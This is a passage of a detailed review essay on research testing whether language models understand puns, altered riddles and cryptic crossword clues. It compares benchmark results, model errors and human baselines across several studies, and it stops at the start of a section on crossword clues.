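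The 2016 paper tested the measures on 435 sentences, which people rated for funniness from 1 to 7. According to Linglib, an online library of linguistic research, ambiguity separated the puns from the non-puns, and among the puns, distinctiveness predicted which ones people found funnier.

The calculation depends only on how strongly words go together, which Kao and colleagues estimated from people's ratings of how related pairs of words are. It doesn't include who bought the boat or why. Replacing "because" with "although" would ruin the joke but, in the simple version above, would barely change the numbers. Readers may still consider the scene when they laugh, but a good table of word associations could be enough to detect many puns, and even to pick out some of the funnier ones, so a high detection score is weak evidence of a situation model.

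The measures also make it clearer what altered puns can test. *Pun Unintended*, by Zangari and Marcuzzo, uses the running example "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon". "Fairy tales" supports the monster, and "long" supports "drag on". Replacing "dragon" with "wyvern", a kind of dragon, keeps the monster but loses the sound of "drag on", so only one meaning is left and ambiguity drops to 0. Even a program that only added up associations between the words actually in the sentence should then reject it as a pun. Rejecting it therefore doesn't show that a model pictured anyone telling a story. A model that accepts it may be following the look of the sentence or guessing at the original.

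### The old collection

Most pun research relies on a collection of texts from SemEval-2017, a competition for language-processing programs. *What's in a pun?* (Palmann and Miller, 2025) describes the collection, which Miller helped to create. It has 4,030 short texts from professional humorists and from online collections of jokes and aphorisms, and each pun plays on a single pair of words. The competing programs were good at detecting puns, moderate at locating the pun word and poor at matching it to the right senses.

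Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *A good pun is its own reword*, tested eight large language models on a cleaned set of puns and non-puns. With a bare instruction, GPT-4 Turbo recognised 98.8% of the homographic puns but only 63.0% of the non-puns, and Google's Gemini Pro recognised 99.8% of the puns but only 16.6% of the non-puns. The researchers also asked every question in two ways, one leaning towards "pun" and the other towards "non-pun". The second wording raised the share of non-puns that Gemini Pro got right by 51 points, but GPT-4 Turbo's by only 5. Adding a definition and six examples raised the share of non-puns that GPT-4 Turbo got right to 75.8%, and raised Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from 62.4% to 80.6%.

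Models recognised homographic and heterographic puns about equally well, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may have grasped the double meaning that both kinds share. But a model that had learned only the style of the collection would give the same result, since both kinds of pun come in the same joke formats. The models' explanations of the puns are better evidence. For heterographic puns, where the alternative word never appears in the text, GPT-4 Turbo's explanations included that word 90% of the time, compared with 97% for human explanations and 55% for GPT-3.5's. Still, these were well-known puns that had been online for years.

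Zangari and Marcuzzo looked for shortcuts in the collection itself by training a simple classifier on short word sequences. They identified six stock patterns among the sequences that best predicted a pun. These include "Old X never die, they just...", "Doctor, Doctor...", "I used to... but..." and lines spoken by a man called Tom, such as one about a trip to a film festival in the south of France that ends "said Tom cannily". Of the 173 test sentences with one of the six patterns, 171 were puns, so a program could get nearly all of them right from the pattern alone.

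This shortcut has only a small effect. The 173 sentences make up 13% of the test, and F1 fell by 2 to 3% when the researchers left them out. So the six patterns can explain only part of RoBERTa's drop from 92.5 on the old collection to about 65 on the newer ones.

To measure the effect of the patterns, Zangari and Marcuzzo built PunnyPattern, a set of 100 puns and 100 non-puns for each pattern. "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke" is a pun, but it stops being one if "chaotic" replaces "a joke". They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.3, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, and a smaller model derived from R1. Precision, the share of a model's "pun" answers that are right, was 15 to 21 points lower than on the old collection, while every model found a larger share of the puns. Both changes would be expected if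 the patterns prompt a model to answer "pun".

The effect varied by model and joke formula, though. GPT-4o's overall accuracy fell by only five points, from 86.8% to 81.7%, while Gemini's fell by 15. "I used to", "never die" and "Doctor, Doctor" misled the models fairly consistently, but "When the..." and the Tom jokes did not. The models had probably learned something about particular joke formulas and, for some formulas, what has to follow.

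### Breaking two hundred puns

For their harder test, PunBreak, Zangari and Marcuzzo took 200 puns, half heterographic and half homographic, and replaced the pun word in each of them in four ways. For the fairy-tale pun, the replacements were:

- "wyvern", a synonym or near-synonym of the pun word, "dragon";
- "prolong", a synonym of the alternative expression, "drag on";
- "brag gone", a nonsense phrase that sounds like the original;
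- "tick", a random word.

None of the 800 resulting sentences is supposed to be a pun. The researchers added 100 random sentences to check whether the models answered "pun" to everything.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers in each group. Each model used the prompt that had worked best for it on the earlier sets. For most models, this prompt required them to support a "pun" answer by naming the pun word and the alternative word, and in some cases also the two senses.

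| | Sounds alike ("brag gone") | Like the pun word ("wyvern") | Random ("tick") | Like the alternative ("prolong") | Original puns | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.5 | 37.3 | 57.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 99.0 |
| Mistral | 37.3 | 29.2 | 53.2 | 44.3 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 49.2 | 51.5 | 90.5 | 94.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 19.2 | 26.3 | 32.7 | 40.5 | 92.8 | 94.3 |
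| DeepSeek R1 | 10.5 | 25.5 | 41.8 | 35.3 | 99.8 | 84.7 |
| R1, smaller version | 9.7 | 28.8 | 34.3 | 38.8 | 96.3 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.8 | 18.2 | 21.5 | 25.3 | 97.0 | 89.3 |

GPT-4o did best overall, but its accuracy ranged from 0.33 on the sound-alikes to 0.59 on synonyms of the alternative word. Six of the seven models did worst on the sound-alikes. The two reasoning models had no advantage. R1 accepted almost every original pun, but also about 90% of the sound-alike versions.

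Replacing a word in the puns affected the models' answers. GPT-4o accepted 93% of the original puns, 68% of the sound-alike versions and 41% of those with a synonym of the alternative word. Gemini's acceptance rate fell much less, from 97% to 88% on the sound-alikes. The three models whose answer probabilities were available to the researchers were very confident when they answered "pun" and much less so when they answered "not a pun".

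Zangari and Marcuzzo then studied the reasons the models gave. They drew 80 wrong "pun" answers from each of three models and hired five native English speakers to assess them with a questionnaire. An answer could contain more than one kind of error.

| Error, out of 80 answers | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the sentence supports one of the senses | 66 | 49 | 50 |
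| The two words neither sound nor look alike | 50 | 39 | 27 |
| A word has the wrong meaning | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| The two senses are too similar | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The models mostly got word meanings right, especially GPT-4o and R1, but made mistakes about whether the words fitted the sentence and whether they sounded alike. One model explained the "wyvern" sentence as a play on "wyvern" and "wizen", meaning to shrivel. It defined both words correctly, but nothing in the sentence is shrivelling and the words don't sound much alike. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that tokenization contributes to such errors.

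### Misunderstanding or repair

Accepting a broken pun can come from not understanding how puns work, but there are at least two other explanations.

Response bias is one possible explanation for the results. GPT-4o doesn't simply answer "pun" to everything, since it rejected 99% of the random sentences. But random sentences don't look like jokes, so this control can't rule out a bias that only joke-like sentences trigger. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect a similar bias. They think training on people's preferences has made models too ready to give the answer a question seems to invite, which here is "pun".

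The difference between prompts supports this. When GPT-4o had to answer only yes or no, it rejected 9.2% of the sound-alike versions and 10.7% of the "wyvern" type. When it also had to name the pun word and the alternative word, it rejected 32.5% and 37.3%. The sentences and the model were the same, so in many cases GPT-4o must have had what it needed to reject the sentence but didn't use it when asked only for yes or no. The six examples in the longer prompts may not have helped much either. The three non-puns were two proverbs and a joke without wordplay, so the models had no example showing that a broken pun should count as a non-pun.

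The other explanation is charitable repair. People constantly correct what they read and hear, and puns depend on it. *Phonological Pun-derstanding* (Jaech, Koncel-Kedziorski and Ostendorf, 2016) gives the example "Don't take geologists for granite", in which the listener has to recover the unspoken word "granted". Palmann and Miller describe research on how much the two words can differ before this fails. A 1974 study of French puns found differences of up to four speech sounds. "Brag gone" differs from "drag on" by about two, a "b" for a "d" and an extra "g". English punsters tend not to change the start of a word, so this change is unusual, but a reader could easily hear "drag on" in it.

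It is still a bad pun at best, because bragging has nothing to do with fairy tales. Zangari and Marcuzzo's rule that the sentence must support both senses is reasonable, but a person might well answer the question "does this text contain a pun?" with "yes, but someone has typed it wrong". The sound-alike versions, on which most models did worst, are also the easiest to repair.

Some of the wrong explanations seem to reconstruct the original pun. One altered sentence is about whether a computer-literate dog's bark would be worse than his "octet". R1 answered that this was a pun on "octet", a group of eight bits, and "bite". Eight bits make a byte, so R1 had evidently got from "octet" to "byte" to "bite", the original pun. In another sentence, German sausage jokes are "just the sausage", and GPT-4o supplied "the wurst". The annotators rightly marked both answers as errors, since "octet" doesn't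 sound like "bite" and "sausage" doesn't sound like "wurst". But their categories group these answers with the "wizen" one, which is pure invention. How often the models misunderstood a sentence, and how often they reconstructed the pun behind it, therefore can't be told from the error counts. Counting the wrong answers that name the original pun's words would help separate the two.

Both alternatives would matter less if people had judged the same sentences and rejected nearly all of them, but *Pun Unintended* reports no such comparison. The five annotators assessed the models' explanations, knowing beforehand that the texts were not intended as puns. Even so, several rated a few of the texts as possible puns. After a pilot round in which the annotators agreed only moderately, the researchers added questions about accidental puns, but dropped them because the answers were too inconsistent.

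The researchers acknowledge that language experts have not fully validated the new sets, that some sentences may be accidental puns, and that the models' training data may include many of the original puns. They wrote the prompts for a Llama model and used them for all seven models. They also leave open whether including a few broken puns among the examples would correct the bias.

### The university's account

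Cardiff University presented the study with much less caution. Its announcement of November 2025, headlined "AI systems don't 'get' the joke", begins by saying that systems like ChatGPT and Gemini only simulate an understanding of wordplay. Camacho-Collados calls the models' understanding of puns "just an illusion". The paper's title also includes the word "illusion", but in the paper he and his co-authors write that the models' scores suggest they "can understand puns to some extent".

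According to the announcement, the models' success in distinguishing puns from other sentences can drop to 20% with "unfamiliar puns", well below the 50% of random guessing. The figure most likely comes from the altered sentences, where Gemini's average was 19%. But those sentences are not puns, and the models had trouble rejecting them. With the same prompt, Gemini caught 98.4% of the 128 unfamiliar puns that the researchers had collected for their new set. On an equal mix of original puns and altered sentences, it would be right about 58% of the time, which is poor but better than guessing.

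Camacho-Collados's remark that models find sentences of the "Old X never die" type funny also goes beyond the study, in which the researchers asked models whether a text contained a pun. A sentence can be funny without a pun, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the nonsense versions may be humorous because they are absurd. The study supports the narrower claim that the models of 2024 and early 2025, when asked, accepted many broken puns and often gave wrong reasons for doing so.

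### When people take the test too

*What do you call a dog that is incontrovertibly true?* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people, which PunBreak does not, though it uses a different kind of pun. The answer to the title's question is "dogma". In all 350 puns in the paper's benchmark, Phunny, the answer is likewise a real word that begins with the name of the animal or object in the question and is otherwise unrelated to it. The researchers wrote the puns themselves, then searched the web and removed 20 that already existed.

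Each pun had two misleading versions, one that replaced the animal or object with a similar word and one that replaced it with an unrelated word. For example, "cat" became "pet" or "bus". A model had to say whether it understood the joke, and explain. Sixty fluent English speakers did the same task.

| | Real puns understood (%) | Misleading puns rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 87.9 | 90.9 |
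| o3-mini | 78.3 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 71.1 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70.0 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4o | 64.9 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 40.3 |
| Phi-3.5 | 14.9 | 47.7 |

Response bias appears here too. Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 rejected more of the misleading puns than any other model, but it also failed on most of the real ones. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini understood more of the real puns than any other model but rejected almost none of the misleading ones.

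Replacing a word with a similar one makes the original pun easy to guess, yet people rejected 94.4% of those versions, more than they did of the versions with unrelated words. They evidently didn't accept a broken joke just because they could have repaired it, which weakens the excuse that models accept altered puns by charitably repairing them. o3-mini accepted "What do you call a van that draws maps? Cartographer", explaining that a cartographer is someone who makes maps, so a van that draws them "plays on that double meaning". The explanation doesn't mention "car", the word needed to repair the pun. Gemini 2.0 Flash came closer with "What do you call a pet that blocks vision? Cataract". It answered that "cataract" includes "cat", a common pet. This repairs the pun, and the result is arguably still a joke, but Cocchieri and colleagues count it as an error because the answer no longer begins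 with the word in the question.

However, o3-mini did seem to know how these puns work. When the researchers gave it only the question and asked for the punchline, it was right 93.9% of the time, compared with 85.7% for people. When asked to write new puns of this kind about given subjects, it succeeded 93.5% of the time, compared with 88.7% for people. A model that can produce "dogma" from "dog" and "incontrovertibly true" can surely tell that "cartographer" doesn't begin with "van". But it had five worked examples showing the rule in those two tasks and none in the judging task, where it seems to have failed to apply the rule without being prompted to.

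Phunny's puns have little to do with situations. The researchers classify 85% of them as having an absurd or illogical set-up. For example, "a dog that is incontrovertibly true" does not describe a possible scene. The solver needs a word that starts with the right letters and has the right definition, which makes these items closer to crossword clues than to stories.

### Newer models and picture puns

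*I See What You Did There* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) runs a similar test with pictures on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are newer than any model in the previous two studies but no longer the latest. The paper introduces a set of 445 image puns and 890 altered versions. In one pun, two pears hold hands like a couple above the caption "We make a great pear". An altered version replaces the pears with apples and the word "pear" with "apple". The picture still shows a couple and the sentence has the same form, but "apple" doesn't sound like "pair".

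When asked whether the picture and caption made a pun, the models recognised nearly all the real puns but also accepted most of the false ones. On puns that depend on sound, GPT-5.1 recognised 93.3% of the puns and rejected 37.9% of the non-puns. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 97.9% and rejected 26.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 97.4% and rejected 13.4%. These newer models still had the problem that Zangari and Marcuzzo found.

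But the results depended heavily on the question. When the models had to explain the pun and name its two words and their meanings, GPT-5.1's rejections of non-puns rose from 37.9% to 91.0% and Gemini's from 26.8% to 68.6%. Claude's rose much less, to 35.3%. GPT-5.1 recognised fewer real puns, 79.4% instead of 93.3%, but its average over puns and non-puns rose from about 66% to 85%, so it was not just answering "no" more often. Gemini lost only one point on the real puns. A low score on the yes-or-no question is therefore a poor guide to what a model can work out about a pun.

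Extra training also helped models reject non-puns. Xu and colleagues trained several smaller models on puns and non-puns with good explanations. One of them, a Qwen model, rejected 20.9% of the sound-based non-puns before this training and 94.8% after it, but its recognition of real puns fell from 94.3% to 73.2%. This suggests that over-acceptance is at least partly a habit that training can change, although the models may also have learned what this particular kind of non-pun looks like.

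For studying situation models, the image test has one advantage over written puns: a model's account of the scene can be checked against the picture. Misled by the word "date" in a caption, one model reported seeing a date, the fruit, in a picture that showed an apple. In other cases a model got the caption wrong, reading "lamp" as "fan", the word in the familiar phrase. In these errors the model followed the usual joke instead of what it was shown, as surface association predicts. The researchers give examples of these errors in the main text but no counts, so it isn't clear how common they are.

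In the same study, an AI judge preferred the reference explanations to GPT-5.1's about 90% of the time. This result is less bad for the models than it sounds, because GPT-5.1 had to work out the pun, while the references came from GPT-4o, which had been given the pun word and both meanings and had made up the caption and scene around them.

### Spoken puns and a pronunciation dictionary

The remaining recent work concerns sound, which accounted for many of the bad explanations in PunBreak. In *Words at Play*, Su, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that accept audio on 4,434 clips. Most were computer-voiced versions of the 2017 collection, and the rest were real speech, including recordings from a pun contest in Texas. On the computer-voiced clips, the audio version of GPT-4o told puns from non-puns with 78.0% accuracy. About two-thirds of these clips are puns, so a program that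 always answered "pun" would score about 67%. Seven of the ten models scored lower than that, though the researchers note that most beat the 50% expected by chance.

Understanding the pun was harder than detecting it. GPT-4o's audio version found the exact pun word in 56.6% of cases. It supplied the alternative word for 85.2% of puns on words that sound identical, such as "sail" and "sale", but for only 59.1% of puns on words that sound similar. Transcribing the speech and giving the text to the ordinary GPT-4o raised the last two figures to 98.4% and 67.0%.

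Su and colleagues also found that people place nearly all pun words in the last 40% of a sentence, while the models' guesses were more spread out. Telling two models to pay particular attention to the second half raised their scores for finding the pun's rough position by about 2.5 points. This small gain came entirely from a hint about the format of jokes, which included no information about what any joke meant.

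*PunGraph* (Su, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from much the same team, adds a pronunciation dictionary that links 46,208 English words to others that sound like them, along with dictionary definitions. Given a pun and its pun word, a language model first proposes an alternative word. If the proposal doesn't sound enough like the pun word, the system looks up candidates that do, and the model chooses among them. On heterographic puns from the 2017 collection, this raised the F1 score of a small Qwen model from 37.5 to 59.2 and that of Llama 4 Maverick from 73.8 to 83.4. GPT-4o scored 79.5 without the dictionary. The researchers describe retrying the model's incorrect answers. If they used the answer key to decide which ones were incorrect, some of the gain comes from giving the model another try only where it was wrong.

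The improvement fits with the view that small models fail on many puns because they don't know which words sound alike. A pronunciation table contains nothing about buyers, boats or storytellers, so if a model gets more puns right with one, failing to represent the scene wasn't what held it back on those puns. However, the test contains only puns, and the system starts with the pun word already identified. Given "Long fairy tales have a tendency to tick", it would look for words that sound like "tick", and the experiment doesn't show whether it could then decide that there was no joke.

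## Altered riddles

Changing a word in a pun usually breaks a link of sound or meaning. Many riddles instead describe a scene that seems impossible until the solver imagines it differently, so altered riddles test more directly whether a model follows the situation. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. If he rides out on Monday instead, there is nothing to solve, because Monday is three days after Friday.

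Anyone who keeps track of the cowboy's visit will notice the difference. A system that recognises only the cowboy, the weekday and the closing question may mention the horse both times. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) built a test on this contrast. They compare it to earlier work by Tomer Ullman, who showed image models two lines arranged like a famous optical illusion about length. The lines really differed in length, but the models reported an illusion.

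### Thirty pairs

The researchers collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick, while keeping the form and length about the same. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday. Another riddle offers a choice of three doors, one of which leads to a lion that hasn't eaten in three years. That door is safe because the lion must be dead. In the altered version, the lion hasn't eaten in only three days, and one of the other doors leads to "a room of nothing".

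Nine models answered all 60 items ten times each, in separate sessions so that one item could not influence the next. The instruction called the items word problems, not riddles, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. The researchers left out 87 of the 5,400 responses because they were empty or ambiguous. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked each response right or wrong and classed its reasoning as literal or, if it relied on a trick or an unusual reading, inventive. A person marked 240 of the responses independently and agreed closely with the model.

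The researchers had planned to accept one answer per item, but found that some items have more than one. A cowboy can ride in on a horse called Sunday and leave on a Monday, so the horse answer still fits the altered riddle. The original riddle also has a literal solution, in which he arrives at midnight as Sunday begins, sleeps, and leaves that morning. The main results use a lenient answer key that accepts such answers.

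For comparison, 100 adults at Princeton University each answered three real and three altered riddles on paper, with no time limit. About ten people answered each item.

The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones, while people got 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones. Over both kinds together, the models scored 67.9% and people 65.8%, so a single combined score would have shown almost no difference between them.

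People gave inventive answers to 63.3% of the real riddles and 11.6% of the altered ones, so most of them changed their approach to suit the question. Their high score on the altered riddles therefore doesn't simply come from taking everything literally. The models gave inventive answers to 82.7% of the real riddles and 49.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, they had looked for a trick.

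The comparison on the real riddles is less fair. The researchers excluded eight answers from people who already knew the riddle, but kept the models' answers to riddles that had probably appeared many times in their training data. The 50.5% therefore measures how well people solve riddles that are new to them, but the 84.9% does not measure this for models.

### What the average hides

The nine models' scores on the altered riddles varied widely. Fascendini and colleagues estimate that they ranged from 30.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, after allowing for some riddles being harder than others. On the real riddles, the same two models were almost level, at 98.8% and 97.8%. The table gives the raw percentages, which are slightly less extreme, and each model's result on a memory test.

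| | Real riddles right (%) | Altered riddles right (%) | Real riddles recalled almost word for word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 | 73.5 | 50.7 | 3 |
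| Llama 3.3 | 73.4 | 50.4 | 10 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | not tested |

The nine language models averaged 50.7% on the altered riddles, but one did much better than the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86%, which is better than people did, while the other eight scored between 35% and 57%. Gemini also changed its approach more sharply than people, giving inventive answers to an estimated 97.6% of the real riddles and 3.4% of the altered ones. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that current language models "have not yet achieved this flexibility", but their results for Gemini contradict this.

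The average also obscures differences among the other eight models. The three that did worst on the real riddles (Haiku, Qwen and Llama) did best on the altered ones, while Opus did best on the real riddles and worst on the altered ones. Scores on ordinary riddles alone would not have distinguished Opus from Gemini.

Small differences in the table mean little. The test has only 30 riddles, so each counts for more than three percentage points, and ten answers to the same riddle provide less evidence than answers to ten different riddles. But the gap between Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro is equivalent to about 15 riddles.

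### What the models remembered

The pattern in the table would make sense if models were recalling answers. To check whether models had memorized the real riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asked it to continue the text exactly. They chose 40% after a pilot, because with 20% it was often unclear which riddle the words came from, and with 60% so little was left that a model could guess it from knowing how riddles usually end.

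Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 13 of the 30 riddles almost word for word. All nine models could recite the one about an echo, which speaks without a mouth and hears without ears. The models that recalled more riddles also solved more of the real ones.

That correlation is weak evidence by itself, because a larger model may both remember more and reason better. The researchers' other analysis avoids this problem by comparing a model's results on riddles it knew well with those it knew less well. Recalling a riddle better by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of solving it by 1.43 and the odds of solving its altered version by 0.76. For a model with an even chance on both, that means about 59% on the original riddle and 43% on the altered one. General ability can't easily explain why a model that knew a riddle better did worse on the altered version, which is easier.

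Memorizing riddles does some harm, but it doesn't determine a model's answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized as many riddles as Opus, yet it rarely gave the old answer when it no longer fitted. Knowing a riddle's wording also doesn't show that a model fails to understand it, since plenty of people know riddles by heart and understand them.

A further control would be to put the same easy question in unfamiliar words. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) did this for logic puzzles. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Proving that they can never all end up the same colour takes some work. If there are 15 purple ones instead, they obviously can, because the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off and all turn maroon. A third version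 has the same easy solution but is about football fans who change teams.

On 64 puzzles of this kind, every model scored higher on the reworded easy version than on the one that resembled the famous puzzle. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55% to 66%. Where a model solved only the reworded version, it could evidently work out the situation, and the resemblance to the famous puzzle misled it. The models still missed many of the reworded puzzles, so familiarity doesn't account for all the errors.

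The written solutions also contained material from the famous puzzles. OpenAI's o1 answered the easy chameleon question correctly, but it used the number argument from the hard version instead of simply pairing off the chameleons. Malek and colleagues found material wrongly carried over from the original in 38 of o1's 97 solutions and in 76 of GPT-4o's.

### Does the format call for a trick?

In nine of the 30 pairs, the question is how something is possible. People don't normally ask how a man could arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday. A listener who assumes the speaker has a reason for asking will look for a catch, and the familiar catch is the horse's name. On this view, a model that answers "the horse is called Sunday" has understood the question quite well and guessed that the person misremembered the riddle. PunBreak's sound-alike puns raise the same difficulty, because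 a reader could also repair them.

Fascendini and colleagues consider a statistical version of this objection. If nearly all riddle-like questions in the training data need a trick, it is rational for a model to look for one. They reply that, whatever this behavior is called, the models are not checking whether the content of the question calls for a trick.

The reply is right about items where the trick answer contradicts the text. In the altered lion riddle, a model that chooses the lion's door because the animal must have starved has misunderstood the situation, even if the question seemed to call for a trick answer. The reply is less convincing for the cowboy riddle, where the horse answer is unnecessary but consistent with everything the altered version describes.

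The bet that the question is the familiar riddle may also be a poor one, because a rational guesser would take the changed word into account. Suppose that of every 100 people who begin a question like the cowboy riddle, 99 mean the riddle and one is asking a plain question with no trick. If one in 200 of those telling the riddle writes "Monday" by mistake, and half of the plain questions end in "Monday", then the two groups produce almost equal numbers of questions ending in "Monday" (99 × 0.005 = 0.495 and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5), so one word can cancel very strong evidence from the format. The horse is the better guess if people misquote riddles much more often than that, but the study has no data on how often they do.

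The best evidence that the wording doesn't force a trick answer is that people mostly answered the same questions literally. But people had a small advantage. Each person answered six items in one sitting, half of them altered, and could have realised that some were straightforward, while the models answered each item separately. The researchers also asked for one definitive answer. This ruled out replying to the altered cowboy question that he left the next day and that the answer about the horse belongs to a slightly different riddle, which might be the most helpful reply.

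Some items also do a poor job of separating the two ways of answering. One riddle asks which is largest, a circle, a square or a triangle, and the answer is the triangle, because the word has the most letters. The altered version offers a tiny triangle, a medium circle and a large rectangle. "Rectangle" is now both the largest shape and the longest word, so a model that counts letters still gets it right. In the researchers' answer key, five of the 30 real riddles have literal answers, such as a kitten for something that looks and acts like a cat but isn't one. These flaws could skew the results in either direction, but they seem too few to produce a 34-point drop. The drop also appeared when the researchers accepted only one answer per item.

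A format can also mislead in the opposite direction. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), models recommended walking to a car wash 50 metres away, which would leave the car behind.

### Time to think

Fascendini and colleagues write that none of the nine models ran with reasoning mode on. If so, the comparison favored people, since a person with no time limit can think of the horse, reread the question and drop the idea before writing anything down.

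For the two Gemini models, however, the statement is probably wrong. The researchers kept the default settings for every model except Qwen3.5, for which they turned reasoning off. According to Google's developer documentation, *Gemini thinking*, both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason by default, and the lowest setting for either is "low", so reasoning can't be turned off. The default for Gemini 3.1 Pro is "high". The best result in the study therefore most likely came from a model that was reasoning, and part of its lead over Opus may be due to a difference in settings. That can't explain the whole lead, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was presumably also reasoning, got only 47.0% of the altered riddles. Google's models also adjust how much they reason to the difficulty of the request, so they may have reasoned little about a one-line riddle.

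Earlier studies, on models from 2024 and 2025, compared the effect of reasoning more directly, and they disagree. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles and found that prompts asking for structured thinking reliably improved models' results on these but didn't close the gap with the originals. In Malek and colleagues' full set of 97 puzzles, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 fell only from 87.6% on the originals to 74.2% on the easy versions, while GPT-4o fell from 75.3% to 19.6%. Reasoning may not explain that difference, since the models differ in other ways too, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons, fell from 93.8% to 62.9%.

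Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found that reasoning often lowered scores. On 80 altered puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.3% without its reasoning mode and 52.8% with it. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B dropped from 67.7% to 37.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. One likely reason for the disagreement is that Jang and colleagues told every model to reason step by step, so the models probably wrote a few steps even with reasoning mode off. A few steps may be enough for a model to check the question's actual wording, while many more may lead it back to the familiar version of the puzzle.

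Another of their experiments fits this explanation. When they cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens, its score on altered competition maths problems rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, but its score on the original problems, which do need long reasoning, fell from 72.8% to 28.7%.

The models' reasoning shows how they drift back to the familiar puzzle. One altered puzzle is based on the famous problem in which a pair of rabbits breeds every month, but here the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model decided that "permanently" must mean "temporarily" and calculated the usual growth. In another case, a model was told that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and treated the word "not" as a typing error.

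Jang and colleagues also had an AI judge check whether the early part of each response reflected the altered puzzle's conditions. Turning reasoning on raised the share of Qwen3-32B's responses that did so from 84% to 96%, but cut its share of correct answers by almost half. Some of the rise may be because the longer responses had more room to mention a condition. But in many of these cases, the early part of the response reflected the fact that made the puzzle trivial, and the model then gave an answer that ignored it.

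## Cryptic crossword clues and the early benchmarks

Models that lost track of the scene in the question failed the altered riddles. A cryptic crossword clue also describes a scene, but the scene is usually irrelevant to the answer, and a solver who keeps thinking about it will get stuck.

### How a clue works

*DARMOK* (Chatterjee, 2026) explains the form with a clue written for the purpose: "Note invested in aluminium raised capital (4)". The answer is LIMA, and the 4 gives its number of letters. The surface reading is a line of business news in which someone put a note (a written promise to pay) into the aluminium market and it brought in money.

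A solver can get from the clue to the answer like this:

1. Find the hidden boundary. A cryptic clue nearly always has its definition at one end, and the rest is wordplay, but nothing marks the join. Here it falls between "raised" and "capital", which the surface reading joins as a verb and its object.
2. Read the definition. "Capital" means a capital city. Rome, Oslo and Riga would fit as well as Lima.
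3. Turn words into letters. "Note" gives MI, the third note of the scale that begins do, re, mi. "Aluminium" gives its chemical symbol, AL.
4. Put one piece inside the other. "Invested in" means that MI goes inside AL, which makes AMIL.
5. Reverse the result. The answer runs down the grid, so "raised" means that the letters go upwards. AMIL backwards is LIMA.

In a cryptic clue, the definition and the wordplay lead separately to the same word, so the solver can be confident of the answer without help from the rest of the grid. An American-style clue would simply be "Capital of Peru", with no such check.

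The table shows seven of the main operations. Apart from Chatterjee's clue, the examples come from *Are LLMs Good Cryptic Crossword Solvers?* by Sadallah, Kotova and Kochmar (2024) and *A Reasoning-Based Approach to Cryptic Crossword Clue Solving* by Andrews and Witteveen (2025).

| Operation | What the solver does | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram | Rearranges letters | "Never upset a Sci Fi writer (5)" | VERNE, from "never" |
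| Charade | Joins pieces end to end | "Wader woman has on (5)" | HERON, from HER and ON |
| Container | Puts one piece inside another | "Note invested in aluminium..." | LIMA, with MI inside AL |
| Reversal | Writes a piece backwards | "Cut up over politician on the French case (7)" | EXAMPLE, from AXE backwards, MP and LE |
| Hidden word | Finds the answer inside other words | "Confront them in the tobacco store (6)" | ACCOST, in "tobacco store" |
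| Homophone | Finds a word that sounds the same | "Sounds like a couple to scale down (4)" | PARE, which sounds like "pair" |
| Deletion | Removes letters | "Research done, primarily on most of magical beings (5)" | DELVE, from the D of "done" and ELVES without its S |

Setters often combine several of these operations in one clue, and they usually signal each with an indicator, such as "upset" for an anagram or "sounds like" for a homophone. Under the strict conventions Chatterjee describes, a setter may not ask for an anagram of a word the solver has to guess, so the letters must appear in the clue or come from a standard abbreviation.

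### A scene to set aside

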